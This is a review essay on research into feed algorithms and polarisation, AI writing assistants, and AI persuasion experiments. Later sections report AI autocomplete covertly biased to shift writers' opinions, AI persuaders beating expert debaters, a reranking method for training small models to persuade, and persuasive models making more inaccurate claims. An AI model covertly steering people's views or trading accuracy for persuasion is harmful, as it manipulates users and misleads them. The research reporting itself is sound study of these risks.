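During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer posts with slurs or other uncivil language. But the researchers detected no change in the users' political attitudes or polarisation.

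Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, list other large experiments on the two platforms that reduced reshared posts, showed people less from sources on their own side, or removed political advertisements. None of these affected polarisation either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the Meta studies exposed the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing the feed.

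These results can't show that the algorithms were harmless, though many people took them as evidence of that. Suppose a man joins Facebook in 2014, the feed shows him an activist's page, and by 2018 he comes to share some of her views. When researchers turn off his ranked feed in 2020, he still follows her and still agrees with her. People in the control group have had similar experiences, so the researchers are comparing two groups that the algorithm has already changed. They find no difference between the groups, just as they would if the algorithm had never changed anyone.

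The X experiment is valuable because it tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off on one platform. If the researchers had only switched it off, they would have reported no political effect, as the Meta researchers did.

This does not prove that Facebook's algorithm had an effect in earlier years. Facebook is built more around friends and family, and its ranking might never have favoured one side. To find out, researchers would need to switch the algorithm on for people who weren't already using it, and few such people are left on most platforms. Some indirect evidence comes from experiments in which people stopped using Facebook entirely, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. As Gauthier and colleagues note, deactivation reduced polarisation in 2018. In 2020 it appeared to reduce support for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the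 researchers had set in advance.

Experiments on individuals also miss how ranking affects the people who write posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranked feeds what spreads, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. This is plausible, but experiments that compare two groups of users can't measure the effect, because it reaches both.

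The null results count against one version of the worry, in which a feed's influence on people's opinions lasts only while they keep seeing it. They also give little reason to hope that turning off the algorithm would undo its past effects.

### Anger and feelings about the other party

Neither the Meta experiment nor the X experiment found that the choice of feed affected hostility between the parties. This is surprising because ranked feeds seem to select hostile posts.

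For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, then asked the users about each tweet. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. Users also said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

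Users didn't particularly want the political tweets the algorithm chose. They liked its overall selection very slightly better than the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). People's general preferences are also mixed. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but among the heaviest users, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% preferred chronological ones.

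Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. That selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed that gives people what they ask for might be more pleasant but also more one-sided. The researchers couldn't test this very well because they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

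A feeling reported just after reading a tweet may fade within hours. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether such feelings last a little longer. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that reordered their ranked feed on X. An LLM scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the posts in participants' feeds.

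After three ordinary days, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X. The researchers found no significant change in how much people used X, liked posts or reposted them. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that the team chose not to remove any posts, to avoid concerns about censorship.

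The first change cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. A few extra hostile posts may do a lot of damage, but the estimates are too imprecise to compare closely. The 95% confidence interval for the warming effect, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

Stray and colleagues ran a longer test on X, Facebook and Reddit, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, which made changes such as promoting posts that both parties would value, pushing down insults and outrage, or adding news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Pushing down toxic posts while promoting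 constructive ones narrowed the gap, as did adding news. The other three alternatives had effects in the same direction, but those could have been due to chance.

Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. If the X result holds up, X's own ranking wasn't the best one for keeping people on the platform.

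These two experiments targeted hostile posts directly, which is probably why they found effects on hostility when the chronological-feed experiments didn't. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. On Facebook in 2020, it showed people less uncivil content but more political content, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

### TikTok and YouTube

There is recent evidence about what TikTok's algorithm shows people, but not about whether it changes their minds. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi set up fake accounts in three US states, trained them on either Republican or Democratic videos, and recorded more than 280,000 recommendations over the 27 weeks before the 2024 election. According to IBTimes UK's *'The Election Was Rigged'*, whose headline goes far beyond the study's findings, the Republican accounts got about 11.5% more material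 from their own side than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more from the opposing side, most of it attacking Democrats. The imbalance remained after the researchers adjusted for the videos' engagement.

A fake account has no opinions to change, and it doesn't skip videos, argue with them or search for something else as a person would. Showing Democrats more attacks on their party could persuade some of them and annoy others. On X, Democrats saw more conservative posts, but their views hardly changed.

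YouTube's recommendations seem less likely to lead viewers step by step to extreme videos than many people feared. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Stray and colleagues cite experiments published in 2025 in which short exposure to one-sided recommendations on a simulated YouTube had limited effects on polarisation. Such short experiments can't rule out slower effects, but together these studies suggest that people's own choices explain a good deal of what they watch.

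### How well does the X result hold up?

The main weakness is that the result for switching the algorithm on depends on 1,206 people, fewer than a quarter of the sample. The confidence interval for the effect on views of the Trump investigations runs from 0.8 to 10.2 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Asking many survey questions also increases the risk that some results are flukes. The combined index reduces this risk because it tests all the political questions about policy and news together, and chance alone would produce a result that large only about 4 times in 1,000. The finding that Republicans and Independents account for the shift is weaker, since Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably.

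These 1,206 people had also deliberately chosen a chronological feed. They were slightly older than the others, more likely to have a degree, and more likely to use X for news. Reweighting the data to correct for such differences barely changed the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits. People who like to control what they read might respond unusually strongly or weakly to losing that control. Newcomers who have never used either feed might also respond differently.

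All the opinions are self-reported, and participants knew which feed they were using, so some could have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. But people who switched the algorithm off could have guessed too, and their answers didn't change. Dropouts are a smaller concern, because about 22% of each group left between the surveys. About 15% of those who finished said they hadn't mostly used their assigned feed, which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

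It is harder to know how well the result applies to feeds today. X has rebuilt its ranking since 2023, and the experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump. A 2021 update to Facebook's feed immediately and lastingly reduced its share of political posts, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), and Meta has since changed its approach to news again. Neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment can therefore establish whether the platforms' current feeds change beliefs. The asymmetry probably still applies, because it depends less on any particular ranking formula than on people keeping the opinions they have adopted and the accounts they have started following.

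### How large are these effects?

For every 100 people who switched X's algorithm on, five or six more came to see the Trump investigations as unacceptable than would have otherwise. On the combined index, switching it on would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 55% of it.

If one voter in five uses such a platform, and its feed gives 5.5 in 100 of those users an opinion they wouldn't otherwise have had, it affects 1.1 in every 100 voters. Close elections are decided by smaller margins, but changing someone's opinion about an investigation is very different from changing their vote, and the experiment found no change in party loyalty.

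The effects on hostility are even smaller. Piccardi and colleagues compare their two-degree effect with about three years of the rise in hostility between American parties. The arithmetic is fair, but the comparison makes the effect sound more lasting than anyone has shown, since they measured it one day after the experiment ended. The six-month experiment gives better evidence that an effect can last, at least while the new ranking stays in place, but its effect on the main polarisation index was only 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to above about 51% of it. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed the ranking for everyone, because their extension didn't work on phones, where most people use social media, and because people writing posts would have a reason to adapt.

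## Does writing with AI change how people express themselves and deal with one another?

Writing with AI changes how people express themselves, and in two experiments it also changed their opinions. The evidence on how it affects the way people treat one another is more mixed. Suggested replies can make a conversation friendlier, but people think less of anyone they suspect of using them. ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

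### When the writing aid has an opinion

Unlike a feed algorithm, which influences people through what they read, a writing aid offers them words to present as their own. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral researcher at Cornell University, and colleagues tested whether these suggestions can change the writer's mind. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the team built a simple word processor and asked 2,582 people to write short essays on disputed questions.

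In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. The control group wrote unaided. A second group saw autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. Suggestions of about 24 words appeared as people typed, and they could accept one by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered questions about their opinions, with unrelated questions mixed in to disguise the purpose.

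On a 1-to-5 scale, people who received biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. If the standard deviation was 1.25 points, which is plausible for such a scale, a half-point shift would move someone from the middle of the control group to above about 66% of it. The roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

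The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks beforehand, then gave some of them suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned left or right depending on the topic. These people's opinions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's didn't. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Waldron (2023) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment. People who wrote about social media with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and also more likely to say they held that opinion.

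Few people noticed that the AI's suggestions were biased. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". In one example, a writer typed "In my view" and the AI continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the US constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Many people would consider that argument reasonable. The suggestions were biased because the AI never offered an argument for the other side, which is hard to notice one sentence at a time.

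The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

### Why writing a sentence might persuade more than reading it

Williams-Ceci told Dolan about three possible explanations, which the experiments weren't designed to tell apart. Suppose a woman with mild doubts about testing accepts a suggestion that tests let universities compare pupils from different schools. She may feel uncomfortable about having written something she doesn't believe, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and adjust her opinion to match it. Or she may read her essay and infer her opinion from it, much as she would infer a stranger's. Or the arguments for testing may be the ones that come to mind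 when she answers the survey.

The results for people who accepted no suggestions seem to count against the first two explanations, since these people never put the AI's words into their essays. But they may have written more favourably in their own words after seeing the suggestions, and could then have persuaded themselves in either of those ways. The suggestions may also have worked better than the list partly because people paid more attention to them. A suggestion appears just when the writer is looking for something to say, whereas a list is easy to skim.

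How long the effect lasts may depend on which explanation is right. If the arguments are just fresh in someone's mind, their opinion should drift back as they think of other arguments. But a person who has concluded that she supports testing may go on supporting it. The researchers measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so they can't say which happens.

The experiments also don't show that commercial writing aids are changing anyone's politics. The researchers deliberately biased the suggestions, which were 24 words long, compared with the few words that email programs typically offer. Most email also isn't about subjects like the death penalty. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election, but the experiments measured opinions on issues, not votes.

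### What an ordinary assistant does to an opinion

An AI assistant can change how a writer's opinions come across even if nobody has set it up to favour a side. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote its own version of each, working from the writer's paragraph, their notes, or only a 0–100 rating of how much they agreed with the proposal. Writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 others then rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

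| How the writer or paragraph seemed to readers | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
| --- | --- |
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so they weren't just saving effort. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI's version, they said it expressed their opinion better.

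These changes may not all be distortions. The study compares readers' impressions of two paragraphs, and the impression from the writer's own paragraph may also be wrong. Someone with firm views may write timidly, so an assistant that makes them sound more confident could give readers a more accurate picture. But most writers didn't want AI to make their political opinions seem more extreme, and it did so anyway. When Röttger and colleagues warned a new group of writers about such changes, the warnings had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it. Training a system to choose less distorting drafts reduced the distortion, but writers then accepted the AI's text less often.

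People can limit the changes by supplying more of their own words. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on a scale, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement score and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph. Naaman told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, which seems sensible given this result.

In another experiment, AI appeared to weaken opinions. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of these 55, 27 had it generate a large part of the essay. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among these heavy users than in the control group. Their essays had about half as many pronouns and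 more statistics and expert opinion. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group.

People who used the AI lightly, for information or advice, wrote essays similar to those of the control group. However, the researchers assigned only access to the AI, and participants chose how heavily to use it. People with little to say about money and happiness may have relied on the AI more, and might have written neutral essays anyway. There were also only 27 heavy users, so a few essays could change the result considerably.

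The two studies may not conflict. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's opinion, sometimes only as a number. In the essay study, people could ask for an essay without giving an opinion, and models often present both sides when given an open question with no instructions. Assistants may therefore exaggerate a writer's opinion when they are given it and leave it out when they are not.

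Abdulhai and colleagues also tested how AI revises finished drafts, which avoids the problem of people choosing how much to use it. They took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, along with an expert's comments and the students' own revisions. They had three AI models revise the same first drafts using the same comments. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of pronouns, nouns and other word classes by less than 5%.

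Some of these edits changed the meaning. One student wrote that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A model told to correct only the grammar removed "perhaps" and added that the country wouldn't be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. No writer reviewed these edits, and a careful writer might have rejected this change. But the British writers usually left the AI's text as it was.

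Such changes can affect decisions about other people's work. A detection tool classed 21% of the peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written and one AI-written review. Scores averaged 4.43 in the AI-written reviews and 4.13 in the human-written ones, a difference of 0.3, although the study's abstract describes it as a full point. The AI-written reviews also included less about whether a paper was clear and more about whether others could reproduce its results. Both sets of reviews covered the same papers, so paper quality can't explain these differences, but reviewers who have AI write their reviews may be more lenient to begin with.

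### AI wording on the web and in speech

A typical AI phrase on a website may show only that someone pasted it there. It doesn't mean that people themselves now write differently.

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at Pew Research Center (2026) ran about 490,000 English-language web pages through a detector that looks for patterns typical of AI text. In a sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, more than a third did. These signs were about ten times as common on .com sites as on .edu and .gov sites, which mostly belong to American universities and government bodies.

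This detector flagged only about 1% of .com pages in 2021, so human writing mistaken for AI text probably explains little of the increase. Such mistakes could become more common if people pick up AI's writing habits. The sample probably under-represents sites that require a login or payment, as Pew Research Center notes in its methodology, so we can learn little from it about private messages or most social media.

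Words that AI models favour, such as "delve" and "testament", have become more than twice as common on newly published pages since early 2023, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Most of that rise happened within the first year. The early 2023 figure probably comes from few pages, because it covers only those published after ChatGPT's release. Since the second half of 2023, these words have become only about a fifth more common, and their use fell slightly in the latest six months. The em dash, a long dash that AI models use heavily, has become more than two and a half times as common over the same period.

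Speech is a better guide than writing to whether people have changed, because nobody can paste text into a live conversation. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words typical of LLMs had become more common in machine-learning conference talks as well as in written abstracts. But conference speakers often work from prepared text, which an LLM could have helped write.

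Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to avoid this problem by studying podcasts. They used software to find 824,634 episodes that sounded like unscripted conversation. To identify words typical of ChatGPT, they had OpenAI's models polish human-written texts, most of them from before ChatGPT's release, and recorded which words the models added. They then estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed a similar path before its release, a technique called a synthetic control. The table shows how far the use of "delve" differed from that estimate.

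| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

Sports podcasts showed no early rise. The pattern extends beyond one word. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common.

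Use of "delve" began to decline around the middle of 2024, when OpenAI made a newer model free and the word was becoming known as a sign of AI text. If the new model had been the only cause, use should have returned to normal. It fell below normal, which suggests that people started to avoid the word. This supports the idea that people can resist an influence once they recognise it.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

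People pick up words from each other in conversation to a similar degree, so this is a normal way to learn language. The difference is that a few models talk to hundreds of millions of people. But the experiment lasted one session, and saying "mug" instead of "cup" doesn't change what anyone believes. Podcast hosts and their guests also aren't typical speakers.

### How people judge messages written with AI

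Suggested replies are short, ready-made answers that a messaging program offers. In 2017 they already made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) asked 219 pairs of people to discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. They randomly gave some participants access to Google's suggested replies without telling their partners.

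People with access to suggested replies sent about 10% more messages per minute. The more someone used the replies, the more cooperative their partner found them and the closer the partner felt to them. The partner also wrote more positively, even in messages they composed themselves. Suggested replies tend to be cheerful, and that tone seems to spread to the rest of the conversation. In a second experiment, conversations were more negative with negative suggested replies than with Google's.

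But the more people suspected their partner of using suggested replies, the less cooperative they thought the partner was. Their suspicions were only weakly related to the partner's actual use of them. The link between suspicion and perceived cooperativeness is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that suspicion made people judge their partners more harshly. They may have suspected a partner because the partner already seemed cold.

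Experiments in which people know about the AI provide better evidence of a penalty. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises research in which readers trusted senders less when they disclosed AI help, because readers took the help as a sign of low effort and insincerity. People who use AI writing tools find them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for close relationships. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which people who sent invitations or condolences seemed less warm if the message appeared AI-assisted.

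*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* proposes that readers learn less about a sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. A kind letter usually suggests that its writer is kind, but if AI helped write it, the sender may only have asked for a kind letter. If this is right, the label should also make a nasty message count less against its sender.

When readers don't know that a writer used AI, it can improve their impression of the writer, as in the British study, where AI made people seem clearer and more confident. In a further test, Röttger and colleagues found that the more the AI had changed such impressions, the more readers trusted the writer. Because writers can gain from using AI and lose from admitting it, they have a reason to hide it. As AI help becomes more common, readers may start to distrust any polished message, even one written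 without AI.

AI help can also make it easier to take part in a conversation, and people writing in a second language may benefit especially. In the British study, AI multiplied the odds that readers would take a writer for a native English speaker by 4.1, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 80%. A job applicant may then have a better chance of being judged on their experience instead of their grammar. The study wasn't specifically about second-language writers, though, so it doesn't show how much they benefit. Yakura and colleagues also warn that words people associate with AI may become a new stigma for those who rely on it to write formal English.

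Weaker writers benefited most in other ways too. With AI, people whose own paragraphs had seemed unconfident came across as 18.3 points more confident, while those who already seemed confident gained only 2.6 points. This makes writers more equal and more alike. A later section discusses whether the same is happening to their ideas.

AI suggestions can also help people respond to someone in distress. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which people received AI suggestions while replying to others who wanted emotional support. Their replies expressed more empathy, especially among those who had struggled to express it before, and the researchers saw no sign that participants relied too much on the tool.

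### Two weeks without an assistant

AI can also affect relationships by replacing conversations people would otherwise have had. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or, as a control, for one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites.

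Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, a small difference. People in that group also reported more in-person contact (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, wider well-being or time spent working.

The researchers considered whether practical AI use might save time that people then spend with friends, or answer questions they would otherwise have asked each other. The results fit the second possibility better. In the fourteen-day group, 7.7% of the written comments about changes in social life mentioned turning to someone for help or company that the person would otherwise have sought from AI. Some people asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. But 42% of the comments reported little or no change.

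The study is unusually direct evidence, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers designed it to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one they found about 3 times in 100. About 14% of the fourteen-day group left before the end, compared with 26% of the control group, though the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. Nearly a fifth of those in the fourteen-day group who finished had used AI during that time anyway, so the true effect could be larger.

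A bigger concern is that participants knew what they had given up and rated their own loneliness. Two weeks after the experiment, the fourteen-day group still reported less loneliness than the control group, and also reported using AI much less. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, usage didn't differ significantly between the groups. The records cover fewer people, so a real difference might not have shown up. If there was no real difference, some participants may have given answers they thought the researchers wanted, and they could have done the same for loneliness.

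All the participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the study excludes people who would have refused, perhaps because they rely on it most. Zhao and colleagues consider assistants too useful to recommend giving them up, and suggest designing them to encourage contact between people. They measured how long participants worked but not how well, so it isn't clear whether the extra company harmed their work.

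## How far can a conversation with an AI move someone's beliefs and decisions?

A text conversation of about 15 minutes with an AI told to persuade them can move people's stated opinions by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. That is more than champion debaters manage, although most of the change fades within months. Researchers know much less about what happens when people ask an AI what to think or do and nobody has told it to persuade them.

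### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text conversation with a human or an AI that argued for the position. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

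The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. They recruited 132 laypeople at random, then held a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The best persuaders in each of these expert groups could win £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

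| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among participants who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders and found no good evidence that any of them was better than the AI.

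Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

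### Why the AI won

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that wrote about as much as a debater and waited about as long before answering. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

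The slower AI made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Its conversations lasted just as many turns, so it wasn't less persuasive because people left early. Participants rated the strength of its arguments and how much they learned from it about 12 points lower. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well their partner understood them fell by about half as much.

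This suggests that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it gave people more information. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims a group made accounted for 89% of the variation in how far the groups moved people. This is only a correlation, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, so the AI's advantage probably didn't come just from writing more.

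It is less clear why more claims persuade people. Each claim could add a little weight, or a longer list could be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People could also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without judging any of them. Only the last explanation comes close to bypassing someone's judgement, and the experiments can't show how much each one contributes.

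Earlier experiments also suggest that information helps models persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some well-known techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the other person's experiences and mostly listens.

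Personal tailoring also did little. Telling the model about a participant's opinions and background, or training it on such data, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are reassuring about AI that tailors its arguments to each person, but the British experiments gave the model limited information. The most detailed profiles contained a participant's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that remembers a year of someone's conversations has far more information, and these experiments can't show whether that would make it more persuasive.

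Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than reading a 200-word message from it. An experiment needs many participants to detect a difference of that size. The difference may also partly reflect the amount of information, since a seven-turn conversation can contain more than a 200-word message.

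### Who could build a persuasive AI

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive in the 2025 experiments. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried training directly for persuasion. They used tens of thousands of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far each reply would move the listener. In new conversations, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive model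 without a large AI company's permission or safeguards.

### The cost in accuracy

An AI that argues mainly with facts could leave people better informed, provided the facts are true. In the 2025 experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But accuracy fell when the models were more persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one experiment were 56% and 70%.

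Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points, or 26 points if they initially disagreed. It would make 22 factual claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across the experiments.

Falsehoods don't seem to make these systems more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't move people any further. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. It's more likely that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs short of good ones.

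Listeners are a weak safeguard against false claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. This applied to both human and AI persuaders, and some of the AI models were more accurate than the humans. But listeners have some chance to question the handful of claims a person makes in ten minutes, while few people would check 37 claims from an AI.

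### Candidates, conspiracy theories and donations

Opinions about well-known politicians move less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which, before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the AI's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is still more than a typical political advertisement achieves. The AI was most effective with people who opposed its candidate, and more effective when it discussed policies than personality.

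The team ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. In another, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, opinions shifted by more than 10 points. Most voters had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, so new information could influence them more.

In these experiments too, most of the AI's claims were accurate, but claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate in every country and with every model, even though the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai think the models may have more information that favours one side. If so, a campaign that follows the rules could still mislead people unintentionally.

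Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. That could have made them more guarded than they would be with an assistant they use every day. It could also have led some to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

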